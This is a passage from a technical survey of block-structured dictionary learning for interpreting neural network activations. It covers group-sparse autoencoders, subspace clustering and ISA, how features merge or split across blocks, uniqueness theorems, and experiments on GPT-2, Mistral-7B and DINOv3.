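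Some regions contained a single word in different contexts, such as "National", and others covered a broad theme, such as films. With more regions, most of Gemma's contained a single word, while Llama's remained mostly thematic. Directions within a region captured further differences, such as film genres. A token's word and its theme are both features, but only one of them can define its region in the mixture.

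In most settings, moving activations towards a region's centre steered the models better than SAE features did. But Bhalla and colleagues found that a mixture of this kind explained only about 55% of the variance in Llama's activations, compared with at least 84% for ordinary SAEs. Fel and colleagues found that such a mixture recovered summed features poorly unless they decoded its subspaces additively.

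### Where clustering can still help

We can choose inputs so that one feature dominates. Bhalla and colleagues used prompts such as "They are {age} years old", with 99 different ages, and took the activation at the last token. Since the prompts differ only in age, subtracting the mean activation removes much of what they share. PCA is then enough, because we already know which prompts belong together. Clustering would help if the prompts varied one of several properties at a time and we had no labels.

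The ℓ1 norm of the coefficients used to rebuild each point gives a rough check of whether the selection worked. Soltanolkotabi and Candès show that this norm is at most of order √b for well-spread points in a b-dimensional subspace, but of order √d for points in random directions, so a threshold can remove such outliers. However, a sum of a few features does not point in a random direction, so it may pass the test.

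Clustering also suits a layer, or part of one, where only one feature is active per token. For example, in Huang and Hahn's toy network, the activations in either feature group's subspace lie on a union of 20 lines.

If we already have a dictionary, we can subtract the contributions of all active blocks except one and cluster the residual. This is difficult because the residual also contains the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't explain. Suppose the dictionary explains 80% of the variance with 32 equally strong blocks that don't overlap. Each block accounts for 2.5% of the variance and the unexplained part for 20%, so only 11% of the residual's variance comes from the block we kept.

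We can avoid this noise by clustering only what a single block contributes across many tokens. If the block has merged three one-dimensional features that are rarely active together, most of its contributions lie on three lines, which the method can separate. However, the method may also split a genuine weekday block into seven lines, so we can't conclude from separate clusters alone that a block has merged unrelated features.

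## Learning blocks when features outnumber dimensions and the groups are unknown

Subspace clustering cannot separate features that are added together. ISA can, but its blocks must be orthogonal to each other, so in GPT-2 Small they can cover at most 768 directions in total. A dictionary with thousands of blocks needs another way to compute codes and a rule for deciding which directions share a block.

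### What fails in ISA

ISA computes a code by multiplying the data point by a matrix of filters. With more directions than dimensions, no matrix can recover the original code. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-pixel image with values (1, 1) and a dictionary of the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The code could be (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) or any weighted average of the two. If features are rare, (0, 0, 1) is the most plausible because it uses only one direction. But a linear encoder that gives the correct codes for (1, 0) and (0, 1) can't produce it, because it has to give the sum of those codes, (1, 1, 0), for the image (1, 1).

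Whitening makes the blocks perpendicular in a complete dictionary, but not necessarily when features outnumber dimensions. For example, three directions of length 0.82 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, produce white data if their coefficients are uncorrelated and have variance one.

The likelihood causes a further problem because it contains the term log |det W|, which is defined only when W is square. This term comes from the normalization constant, which makes the probability density integrate to one. Without this term, the likelihood is highest when every filter is zero. With more filters than dimensions, the constant is an integral that is extremely difficult to compute.

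Score matching avoids the normalization constant by fitting only the slope of the log density with respect to the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues used it to learn 512 single filters from photographs reduced to 128 dimensions. The filters resembled those from ICA, though some had more stripes. For an overcomplete version of ISA, they cite Utsugi (2001). However, score matching learns filters, not a dictionary. The filters respond linearly, so several overlapping filters can respond to the same feature.

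### Blocks that inhibit each other

Paiton, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Subspace Locally Competitive Algorithms*, keep the dictionary and make its blocks compete to explain each image. Every block has an internal state u_g, a list of b numbers that changes over time. If the directions within each block are perpendicular, the states follow

τ du_g/dt = x D_gᵀ − Σ_{h≠g} z_h D_h D_gᵀ − u_g

where τ sets the speed. The term x D_gᵀ measures how well the image matches the block. The sum is inhibition from other active blocks, which grows with their strength and their overlap with block g. The code z_g is the block soft-threshold of u_g, so a block inhibits others only once its state is longer than λ. When the states stop changing, the code satisfies the same two conditions as the group lasso solution.

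In the earlier example, x is 5 times a direction in block A, block B contains a direction with cosine 0.6 to that one, and the threshold λ is 2. The image drives A with 5 and B with 3. If each state moves halfway to its target at every step, B's state reaches 2.1 on the second step, so B briefly switches on. By then A has a code of 1.75 and inhibits B, whose state falls below the threshold on the fourth step and settles at 1.2. A's code settles at 3 and B's at zero. A linear filter along B's direction would still output 3.

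To learn the dictionary, Paiton and colleagues let the codes converge and then adjust the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. They also penalise overlap between directions in the same block. Without this, the block penalty would favour filling a block with copies of one direction, just as a topographic penalty favours filling a neighbourhood with copies.

They trained the model on 16 × 16 patches with 320 blocks of four directions each, which gave five times as many directions as pixels. Directions in the same block shared properties such as orientation or position. Blocks differed in which changes to the image left their norm the same. These included changes in phase, position, orientation, edge length and spatial frequency, whereas ISA's blocks had mainly been invariant to phase.

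Paiton and colleagues also compared their model with a complete ISA model on video from a camera worn by someone walking around a campus. Their model's block norms were steadier from frame to frame, which they attribute to hysteresis, meaning that the states depend partly on previous frames. The evidence is visual, and the models differ in both the number of directions and how they compute codes, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Photographs also have no known true blocks, so there is no recovery rate to calculate.

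### Learning groups and directions in turn

Paiton and colleagues fix the block size and let training fill the blocks. Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar (2010), in *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations*, learn the grouping as well. They assume that we know the number of active blocks s and the largest block size b. They start with K-SVD, a standard method for learning single directions, and then repeat these steps:

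1. Find a code for each signal with at most sb single directions.
2. For each direction, list the signals that use it. Merge the two directions or blocks whose lists overlap most, and continue until every further merger would exceed the largest block size.
3. Recompute the codes with block orthogonal matching pursuit.
4. For each block, take the signals that use it and subtract what all other blocks contribute. A singular value decomposition of the remainder gives the block's new directions and codes.

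In their small example, four directions represent four signals with seven nonzero coefficients in total. Each direction starts as its own block, and merging directions 1 and 3, and then 2 and 4, reduces the total count of active blocks from seven to four, one per signal. Step 4 updates all directions of a block together. Updating them separately can leave two directions on the same line, so that together they remove only one component of the remainder.

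Rosenblum and colleagues tested the method 50 times on 5,000 signals in 30 dimensions. The true dictionary had 60 random directions in 20 blocks of three, and each signal used two blocks. They counted a block as recovered only if it almost coincided with a true one (average squared cosine above 0.9999). Without noise, the method recovered 93% of the blocks. K-SVD failed to recover the dictionary. The same block updates with a fixed, arbitrary grouping also failed, so learning the groups was essential.

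The method had clear limits even at this scale:

- **Active blocks.** It did nearly as well as an algorithm that knew the true dictionary when up to three blocks were active, but not with four or more. When Rosenblum and colleagues supplied the true directions, the grouping step worked perfectly with up to five active blocks and failed with six. Six blocks also exceed the uniqueness limit 2sb ≤ d, since 2 × 6 × 3 is 36.
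- **Noise.** When the noise had at least a tenth of the signal's variance, K-SVD reconstructed the signals better than the true dictionary with its true blocks did. K-SVD had eight coefficients per signal and two blocks had only six, which probably helped it fit the noise.
- **Block size.** If the true sizes lie in a range, allowing large blocks from the start produces too many nonzero coefficients in step 1. It works better to base step 1 on the smallest size and allow mergers up to the largest.

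If a dictionary leaves 20% of an activation's variance unexplained, the unexplained part has a quarter of the variance of the explained part, which is well above the noise limit in this test. But this comparison is too pessimistic, because a three-dimensional block picks up 10% of evenly spread noise in 30 dimensions and only 0.4% in 768.

### Why a block penalty merges features

Step 2 has no minimum overlap, so it can merge directions that are never active together. Rosenblum and colleagues allow this because merging is "always beneficial" to their objective. The same incentive to merge exists in any dictionary that penalizes active blocks.

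Suppose two one-dimensional features have perpendicular directions and strength 1. They can occupy separate blocks or share one:

| Features present | Separate blocks, either penalty | Shared block, l2,1 | Shared block, l2,0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

If two directions are both active on a share q of tokens, putting them in one block lowers the average penalty per token by 0.586q with l2,1 and by q with l2,0. The grouping step above maximizes the l2,0 reduction, since the overlap between two lists is the number of signals on which both directions are active. A block top-k gate creates a similar incentive because putting both directions in one block frees one of the k places for another block.

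Putting two features in the same block never increases their l2,1 penalty. If the features are independent and each is present on 1% of tokens, sharing a block reduces the penalty by only 0.3%. If each is present on half of the tokens where the other is, sharing a block reduces it by 15%.

Grouping two directions into a block can reduce the sparsity penalty about as much for two separate features that fire together as for one two-dimensional feature. If a code of length 1 is equally likely to point in any direction of a plane, the penalty averages 1.27 with two single directions and is 1 with a block. For a two-dimensional feature present on 1% of tokens, the block reduces the penalty by an average of 0.0027 per token. The reduction is the same for two separate features that are both present on 0.47% of tokens. Co-firing alone therefore can't distinguish one two-dimensional feature from two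 related one-dimensional ones.

The codes inside the block also help show whether it holds one multidimensional feature or several scalar ones. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a block should be active or inactive as a whole, because coordinates that switch on independently are scalar features. If two scalar features each appear on 1% of tokens and coincide half the time, only one of them is active in two thirds of the block's active codes, so those codes lie on one of two lines. If the two always coincide, we have to check whether their strengths vary independently, as in the separability test of Engels and colleagues.

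In *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders*, Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder with ten blocks of 16 directions on handwritten digits. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learned pen strokes, but the blocks learned whole digits. Clustering the block codes with k-means matched the digit labels for 74.5% of test images, compared with 54.1% for ordinary sparse codes. Theodosis and Ba, in *Learning Silhouettes with Group Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar class silhouettes in a dataset of small colour photographs. The strokes of a 7 usually occur together, so putting them in one block keeps the group-sparsity penalty low. This grouping is useful for recognizing digits, but it doesn't show that a 7 is a single 16-dimensional feature.

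A larger penalty for larger blocks discourages merging separate features, but it also encourages splitting multidimensional ones. With the figures used earlier to illustrate the spike-and-slab penalty of Fel and colleagues, the penalty is 7.6 for a single direction and 10.3 for a block of two. Two equally common features then reduce the total penalty by sharing a block only if each is present on more than about 53% of the tokens that contain the other. But the weekday feature could also use seven single directions, one per day, which would reduce its penalty from 10.3 to 7.6 per token. Any extra penalty for a block favors such a split, while without one, merging features adds nothing to the penalty.

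The remedy also requires blocks of different sizes in the same dictionary, since otherwise every block incurs the same penalty. Jerpelea and Ananthram say their attempts to mix block sizes failed because features locked into blocks of the wrong size early in training.

### Models with shared scales

A probability model can penalize unsuitable mergers without an explicit charge for size. In *Group Sparse Coding with a Laplacian Scale Mixture Prior*, Garrigues and Olshausen (2010) give each coefficient a Laplacian distribution, which leads to an l1 penalty. The penalty's weight varies, and all coefficients in a group can share it. If the weight has a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β, inference can alternate between two steps:

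1. Find the code with an l1 penalty, using the current weight of each group.
2. Set each group's weight to (α + b)/(β + Σ|a_i|), where the sum runs over the group's coefficients.

With α = β = 1 and groups of four, an inactive group has a weight of 5. If the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 4, its weight falls to 1. Activity in one coefficient therefore makes it easier for the others to become active.

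Averaging over the weights gives a probability density for the coefficients. For two features with α = β = 1, the negative logarithm of this density is:

| Values of the two coefficients | Separate weights | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| (5, 5) | 8.55 | 7.89 |
| (5, 0) | 4.97 | 6.07 |

Lower scores are better. Sharing a weight lowers the score when both features are inactive or both are strong, but raises it by 1.1 when only one is strong. The l2,1 penalty on the code (5, 0) is the same whether or not the features share a weight. The score behaves differently because a probability density has to integrate to one, so making some codes more likely makes others less likely. If the two features really have separate weights, the model with separate weights fits better on average.

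This helps against accidental mergers, but two related features that usually appear together would still favour a shared weight. The density also depends on the sum of the code's absolute values rather than its length, so rotating the basis changes the density. A shared scale therefore suits several meaningful directions that vary in strength together better than it suits a plane in which every basis is equivalent. To compare groupings properly in an overcomplete dictionary, we would also have to add up the probabilities of all codes that could have produced each activation.

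Karklin and Lewicki (2009), in *Emergence of complex cell properties by learning to generalize in natural scenes*, do not assign directions to separate groups. Each unit of their model changes the variance of the image along many directions at once. With unit activities y_j and directions b_k, written as row vectors, the covariance C of an image patch is

log C = Σ_j Σ_k y_j w_jk b_kᵀ b_k

where log is the matrix logarithm. A positive weight w_jk means that unit j increases the variance along direction k, and a negative weight means that it reduces it. If only one direction of length one is involved and y_j w_jk is 1.39, the variance along it becomes four times as large. A direction can have large weights for several units, and the model learns these weights from the data.

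The units describe how an image region varies, without giving a coordinate along each direction. For weekdays, such a unit could show that activations vary within the weekday plane, but not which day the text mentions. We would still need a dictionary to identify the day.

### What the data can determine

As in ISA, the data can't determine the order of the blocks or the basis within each one. *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2011) therefore treats dictionaries that differ only in these ways as equivalent.

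For single directions, *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) finds that a large enough random sample typically determines the dictionary up to order and scale. Kong and Lucey (2015), in *On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding*, prove a version for blocks. Suppose that

- the directions of any 2s blocks in the true dictionary are linearly independent, and
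- a second dictionary, with blocks of the same size, can rebuild every possible sum of s true blocks from s of its own.

The two dictionaries then contain the same subspaces. This is possible because a block can be found from its sums with other blocks. If the directions in three blocks A, B and C are all linearly independent, the sum of A and B intersects the sum of A and C exactly in A.

The theorem doesn't directly limit the number of blocks, because generic dictionaries of any size satisfy the independence condition when 2sb ≤ d. Superposition therefore doesn't rule out uniqueness in principle. Directions shared between blocks are an obstacle, since *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (2011) shows that even with a known dictionary, recovery requires that any two subspaces meet only at the origin.

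The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The theorem assumes there is no noise and requires every combination of blocks to occur, which no dataset could provide for a dictionary with thousands of blocks. It also assumes we know b. If all features are one-dimensional and we fit blocks of two, any pairing of the features is possible, as it was in ISA. The reconstruction error is the same for every pairing, and a block penalty favours the pairs that most often occur together.

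If we also don't know how the directions are grouped, the uniqueness proof in *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* assumes that we can test every possible grouping, which the paper describes as impractical. Even the 60 directions in Rosenblum and colleagues' test can form 20 blocks of three in about 10^48 ways.

Uniqueness also doesn't imply that training will find the right dictionary. Theodosis and colleagues prove a result about training for an autoencoder that applies one block soft-threshold and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. Gradient descent brings each block closer to the true one until it reaches a small neighbourhood of it. Their main assumptions are:

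- The block size is known, and at most about log d blocks are active. For d = 768, the natural logarithm is 6.6.
- The blocks overlap little, and the norms of active codes lie between fixed limits.
- Codes in different blocks are uncorrelated, and every set of active blocks is about equally likely.
- Training uses unlimited data and starts close to the true dictionary.

The condition on the threshold limits how far the starting directions can be from the true ones. For three active blocks of two directions each, with norms between 4 and 5, each direction can be off by at most about 5 degrees, even if the true blocks don't overlap. With 32 equally strong active blocks, the limit is about 0.6 degrees.

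In their simulation, training worked from a starting point much further from the true dictionary. They used 500 blocks of two directions in 950 dimensions, with three blocks active, and the starting directions had an average correlation of about 0.15 with the true ones. The learned dictionary moved towards the true one, and in heavy noise it ended closer than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did. But the dictionary had only 5% more directions than dimensions. The starting point was also a distorted copy of the true dictionary, so each block already had a correct counterpart, and the simulation did not test whether training can discover the groups.

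Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem about global minima does not require a good starting point, but it covers only the case where one feature is present at a time, so two features can never fire together and merge. They also prove that the number of samples needed to estimate a subspace within a block grows only polynomially. They do not prove that training will learn the right blocks when several features are present at once.

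The convergence theorem assumes that all sets of blocks are about equally likely, and this matters most for merging features. With 4,096 blocks and 20 active, any given pair would be active together on about 0.0024% of tokens. If weekdays and months each appear on 1% of tokens and half of those tokens contain both, they occur together on 0.5% of tokens, about 200 times as often. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the pairs of features that a block penalty most strongly favors merging.

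## Testing a block dictionary on network activations and recognizing its failures

The theorems on dictionary learning do not cover many related features at once, so only experiments can show whether training has found the right blocks. Nobody has a list of a network's true features to compare with. It therefore makes sense to start with data whose features we know and work towards the network:

1. Train on synthetic data and check whether single blocks recover the known features.
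2. Train again with different random seeds and check whether the same blocks return.
3. Count how many blocks each feature occupies and how many features each block holds.
4. Measure how many of its dimensions each block uses.
5. Change a block's contribution inside the network and see whether the output changes as expected.

Interventions come last because a changed output is hard to interpret while the block might hold half a feature or three.

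### Recovering known features

Fel and colleagues built activations from 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half of the features were line segments, and the others were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices, each in a random subspace of two or three dimensions. Every activation was the sum of four features, without noise. To score a dictionary, they matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence, then measured how much of the variance in the feature's true contribution that block alone explained.

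| Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 |
| The three block designs | 0.93–0.97 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, decoded additively | 0.88 |
| SMixAE with signed codes and a block top-k gate | 0.85 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| SAE with single directions | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |

The SAE did poorly even when it could use as many latents as the feature has dimensions. SMixAE, another recent dictionary with multidimensional units, uses a function that suppresses negative values. Its score rose with signed codes and a block gate, which fits the argument that a ReLU confines a block to a cone.

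These data are much easier than a network's activations. The features have 237 dimensions in total, less than twice the 128 available, while the GPT-2 dictionaries have 32 directions for every dimension. Fel and colleagues also reported each method at its best settings, which for the Vanilla version meant four active blocks, the true number of features.

The score also depends on the design. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) rebuilt the benchmark and trained each design three times. The Vanilla version explained 0.97 of the variance on average, the Group Lasso featurizer 0.93 and the Grassmannian version 0.87. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested only the Grassmannian version, with three directions per block instead of four, and got 0.77. The Grassmannian version's lower scores are a reason for caution, because Fel and colleagues used it for most of their work on real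 networks.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also compared blocks with SAE latents that they grouped after training, using two methods based on how latents fire together. When features occurred independently, the grouped latents explained 0.60 and 0.65 of the variance. When features were correlated, these scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59, while the blocks stayed at 0.77. The blocks' stability is a little surprising, since block gating also favors merging features that occur together. Perhaps the blocks did not have enough room to merge them, because most of the curved features need all three directions of a block.

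### Repeating the training

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten dictionaries on the same data, changing only the random seed. A single block almost always recovered a segment, sphere, helix or torus, but results for the other shapes, including the circle, varied by seed. When one or two blocks did not capture 80% of a feature's variance, eight did not either. Every feature fit into a single block in at least one run, so none was inherently too complex for one block.

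The part of this test that compares two runs also works on a real network, because it requires no list of true features. In the synthetic data, the activity of most blocks in one run closely matched that of one block in the other. The match was weaker for blocks whose features tended to split. If a block has no counterpart in other runs, we should suspect that it holds only part of a feature.

### Features split over several blocks

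Jerpelea and Ananthram first suspected that their settings were causing features to split across blocks. They tried 128, 256 and 512 blocks, and features split every time, even when there was exactly one block per feature. Raising the number of active blocks from four to six and then eight made the splitting worse, and with eight, every feature was split.

This is a problem for top-k gates on real activations, where we don't know how many features are active and the number probably varies between tokens. Whenever the gate selects more blocks than there are active features, the extra blocks can split features that already have a block by encoding further pieces of them. In an SAE with single directions, splitting instead happens when the gate selects too few.

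The two blocks that share a feature end up almost perpendicular, so clustering by similar directions would miss them. Joint activity is a better clue but not a strong one, because the two blocks don't usually activate together, though they do so more often than chance would predict.

Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that both blocks in a pair begin to specialize in the same feature around the third epoch (pass through the data), and that each then learns only from the activations on which the gate selects it. This would reinforce whatever distinguishes the two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram do not consider the question settled, because two perpendicular halves would reconstruct the feature best together, and the gate leaves little room to select both.

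Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the gate chooses blocks:

1. Go through the blocks from the largest norm downwards and keep a list of accepted blocks.
2. If a block's subspace overlaps with that of an accepted block by more than 0.1, skip it and count a win for the accepted block. Otherwise, accept it.
3. Stop when the list contains k blocks.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, let the one with more wins exclude the other permanently.

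The contest starts after about 16 epochs. Crossing the lower threshold isn't enough to remove a block permanently, because many pairs overlap early in training and later settle on different features. If two blocks share a feature, excluding one at a time trains each to reconstruct the whole feature alone. They become more alike until their overlap passes 0.5 and one is removed.

On the data with correlated features, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. It may suit a real network less well, because distinct features can occupy overlapping subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi examined the 500 most active blocks of a GPT-2 dictionary and, for each pair of blocks, measured the largest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The median was 0.13, roughly what random subspaces would give, but 0.16% of the pairs, or about 200, had a cosine above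 0.5. Some of these pairs may be split features and others distinct features that overlap, and a tournament could suppress a block in either case. If a dictionary contains even one such pair, the coherence guarantee holds only when a single block is active.

Splitting also occurs in real vision models. Jerpelea and Ananthram removed blocks from DINOv3 and CLIP activations and measured the effect on labelled photographs. The blocks influenced the features they represented, but most features were spread over several blocks, so the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect. They describe this experiment only briefly and give no figures.

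### Merged features and mixed block sizes

Besides the blocks that each held up to three line segments, Jerpelea and Ananthram found another form of merging in a crosscoder, a dictionary that two models share. Each block has one code for both models but a separate decoder for each. In a test with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, a block often held one feature from the first model and an unrelated one from the second, because the two decoders used different coordinates of the code. They can't do this with an ordinary latent, which has only one number. Reserving some blocks for each model made these mixed blocks much rarer.

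In an ordinary dictionary, spare directions invite merging, so Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained one with 128 blocks of one direction, 38 of two and 90 of three. They tried four ways of choosing the active blocks:

- **The largest norms.** Blocks of three won too often. Most segments ended up in them, and the curved features collapsed.
- **The largest norms after division by √b.** Now the blocks of one won too often.
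- **The largest norms after subtracting a charge proportional to b.** This failed in a similar way.
- **A threshold with a penalty on the number of active units.** This failed too.

The first failure was predictable from Huang and Zhang's finding that the group lasso favours large groups. The usual correction, a weight of √b, did not help. That weight suits noise, whose length grows with √b, but the length of a real feature need not grow with its dimension. In Fel and colleagues' version of the data, all features have the same average strength. If a feature of strength 1 fills a block of three, dividing by √3 lowers its score to 0.58, while a segment of the same strength keeps a score of 1.

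Dictionary learning also makes the bias more harmful. In a regression, the bias affects which groups the method selects, but not what they contain. In a dictionary, the blocks selected early also receive the training signal, so features end up in them. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that the mixed dictionary would reach a lower loss than one with equal blocks if every feature were in a suitable block. But moving a feature to another block raises the loss for a long time before lowering it, so gradient descent does not reach that arrangement.

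### How many dimensions a block uses

Blocks in DINOv3 have about three dimensions on average, measured by stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's codes divided by the variance along their strongest direction.

A block with a stable rank of three may still need more than three directions. Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary with b = 16 on InceptionV1, whose neurons and SAE latents each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations. One block responded to curves of every orientation. As they turned an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, which they divided into harmonics:

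| Harmonic | Share of variance | Returns to the same point after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 59% | 360° |
| Second | 18% | 180° |
| Third | 12% | 120° |

Each harmonic takes up a plane, so these three need six dimensions. If the variance within each plane is split evenly, the strongest direction has 29.5% of the total, and the stable rank is only about 3.4. A block of three directions would leave out part of this feature.

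Any closed loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so Fel and colleagues checked that the higher ones were not an artefact. They kept only the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced the rest with noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics each made up about 0.04% of the variance in the output. The network's own response contained even more of both harmonics than the block's output for that response. The second harmonic also explains why some curve neurons do not distinguish a curve from the same curve rotated by 180 degrees.

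The best block size for a whole dictionary is less certain. The Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions of DINOv3 activations with two to four directions per block, and the Vanilla version with one to three. Fel and colleagues say that the differences near the minimum are small and that only the general trend is reliable.

They also tested whether DINOv3 blocks represent lighting. They rendered twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions, then looked for blocks whose contributions changed with the lighting. The norm of one block followed the object's brightness at every height of the sun, and another block followed the amount of shadow. Both responded to all twelve models, which is good evidence that they represent lighting and not particular objects. But since the norm was enough to follow brightness, a single direction might have followed it equally well. The curve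 experiment is a better test of whether a block's coordinates carry information.

Fel and colleagues intervened on SDXL, an image generator. While it generated a picture of a pretzel, they moved the code of a pretzel block to different points, which changed the picture. Nearby points gave similar pictures. These results are individual examples, so they don't show how reliably the intervention works.

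### Guiding blocks with labelled objects

Labels might help when training alone doesn't gather a feature into one block. Chang and Krutsylo used photographs in which people had outlined objects from 75 categories to guide the training of a Vanilla dictionary on DINOv3. They initialized one block per category with the strongest directions among the activations on that object. After some ordinary training, they added one loss that rewards a block for reproducing the difference between an object and its background, and another that rewards it for having a larger norm on the object than elsewhere.

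The table compares dictionaries with 4,096 blocks of 12 directions each. Capture is the share of the difference between object and background that a single block reproduces. Localization measures how well the block's norm ranks patches on the object above other patches.

| Training | Capture | Localization | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4% | 51.7% | 80.4% |
| With starting directions from objects | 23.6% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
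| With both added losses as well | 42.3% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| With automatically adjusted loss weights | 42.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The starting directions mainly helped the blocks find the objects, and the losses gathered information about an object into one block. But more than half of the difference between an object and its background remained outside the chosen block. Not all of this is splitting, because a dog differs from its background in fur, colour and shape, which may be separate features that belong in separate blocks.

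Chang and Krutsylo also used a language model to judge whether the places where a block responded most strongly shared a specific meaning. In dictionaries with 75 blocks, it judged that 93% of the picture pairs did with guidance and 60% without. A second language model gave lower scores but also rated the guided blocks higher. Some of the benefit extended to objects whose labels were not used in training. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, one block detected 66% of the pictures with such an object, compared with 57% without guidance.

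The experiments also tested larger blocks, going from 8 to 12 directions per block with 1,024 blocks. Capture rose from 43.5% to 44.3% with guidance but stayed at 22.5% without it, even though the variance explained without guidance rose from 70.7% to 72.4%. The extra directions evidently improved the reconstruction without bringing more of an object into one block, so better reconstruction from larger blocks is not evidence that features are less split.

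### Results on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi tested blocks on GPT-2 Small and Mistral-7B. One of their main measures is absorption, which occurs when the usual latent for a feature is weak or inactive and other latents represent the feature instead. For example, a latent for words that begin with S might stay inactive on "Sunday" because a latent for Sunday also represents its first letter. They measured absorption for first letters and for ten concept families, including weekdays, months, countries and colours.

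The table compares blocks of six directions with three kinds of SAE on GPT-2. Each dictionary has 24,576 directions, with about 120 active per token. The middle column gives the best SAE for each measure.

| Measure | Best SAE | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption of first letters | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Absorption in concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
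| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of predicting activity from a description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

On the first measure, 100% means GPT-2 predicts text as well as it does with its original activations, and 0% means it predicts as badly as it does with those activations set to zero. Blocks therefore lose 1.3%, compared with 0.3% for the best SAE. Blocks are also slightly harder to describe in words, which would make sense if one block covers several related values.

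A classifier could use one block or up to six latents to identify the family member, such as which weekday a text mentions. When it could use up to 24 directions, it scored 94.8% with blocks and 86.7% with the best SAE. Much of the missing information was therefore in the SAE, but spread over more latents.

Blocks did not always have less absorption than SAEs. With 60 active directions, an SAE had slightly less first-letter absorption (9.1% against 10.7%), though blocks did better on concept families at every sparsity tested at this width. On Mistral-7B, first-letter absorption was 25.9% with blocks and 66.1% with a published SAE, but the two dictionaries differed in size and in the amount of training data.

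Merging could also explain part of the result for families. One GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in a different region of the block. The block may represent a single feature for time, or several related features that share it because they often occur together. Either would give low absorption and let a classifier tell Monday from Tuesday. To distinguish them, we would have to check whether the categories vary independently when a text mentions more than one.

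In smaller GPT-2 dictionaries with 120 active directions, going from two to eight directions per block reduced family absorption from 51.4% to 5.1%, while first-letter absorption showed no clear trend. But with 240 active directions, blocks of six had less family absorption than blocks of eight. Larger blocks also gave slightly worse reconstructions. The nuclear-norm penalty is meant to make the exact block size matter less, but the direct evidence that it adapts a block's rank comes from synthetic data, where it did so only partially.

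In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found rings for both days and months in the raw activations after subtracting each sentence's average. Moving an activation around either ring changed the model's calendar predictions. In their block dictionary, a single block contained all twelve months in order around a ring, but months were still split across eight blocks that responded specifically to month names. The two most important of these blocks accounted for 67% of their total activity. In the published SAE, 77 latents met the same criteria, and the 12 most important accounted for 28%.

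The month circle in their GPT-2 dictionary is weaker evidence. They fitted a projection that maps each month's average code towards its position on a calendar circle. With six coordinates and only twelve months, this projection would explain about half the variance in the calendar positions even if the codes were random.

**Interventions.** Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral-7B prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and changed the activation at the first mention of the day. They either removed the activation's component in the weekday block's subspace or replaced the day with an unrelated noun and added the block's average contribution. They did the same for months. The table shows the probability that the next word is a weekday or month.

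| Intervention | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 86.1% |
| Remove the block's subspace | 45.2% | 40.9% |
| Unrelated noun | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Unrelated noun, with twice the block's average added | 80.1% | 78.7% |

Removing other blocks or random subspaces had almost no effect. Control vectors of the same length as the added vectors in the table raised the probability to at most 11.3%. The blocks therefore have a specific effect on the output, although the model still often names a day or month after they are removed. The experiment tests whether a block signals "weekday", but not whether its angle specifies the day, because the added vector is an average over all days. Averaging largely cancels out the ring and leaves mostly the direction common to all days.

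### Whether blocks suit language

Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks suit language and video poorly. They expect different kinds of structure to need different units, for example when features form hierarchies, overlap or depend on time. The studies of persistence across tokens support part of this concern, since a block dictionary that treats every token separately ignores the order of the text. But an ordinary SAE also ignores order, so this is no reason to prefer single directions to blocks.

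Dalili and Mahdavi's results show that blocks can represent some features of language better than single directions do, but not that most features are like this. Weekdays, months and colours are among the most likely candidates for multidimensional features, and Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret. Blocks gave clear gains for concept families and less consistent gains for first letters, which suggests that they suit some of what a language model represents.

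The worse reconstruction on GPT-2 is not strong evidence against blocks either. An SAE can combine any 120 of its directions, while a block dictionary must choose them in sets of six, so we would expect the SAE to reconstruct better on almost any data. Specifying which units are active takes about 1,089 bits per token for the SAE and 179 for the blocks, and this difference could make up for a considerably larger error. Fel and colleagues used description length to compare the two on DINOv3 for this reason. Making the same comparison on a language model, counting the bits needed for both the codes and the remaining error, would test their doubt more directly.
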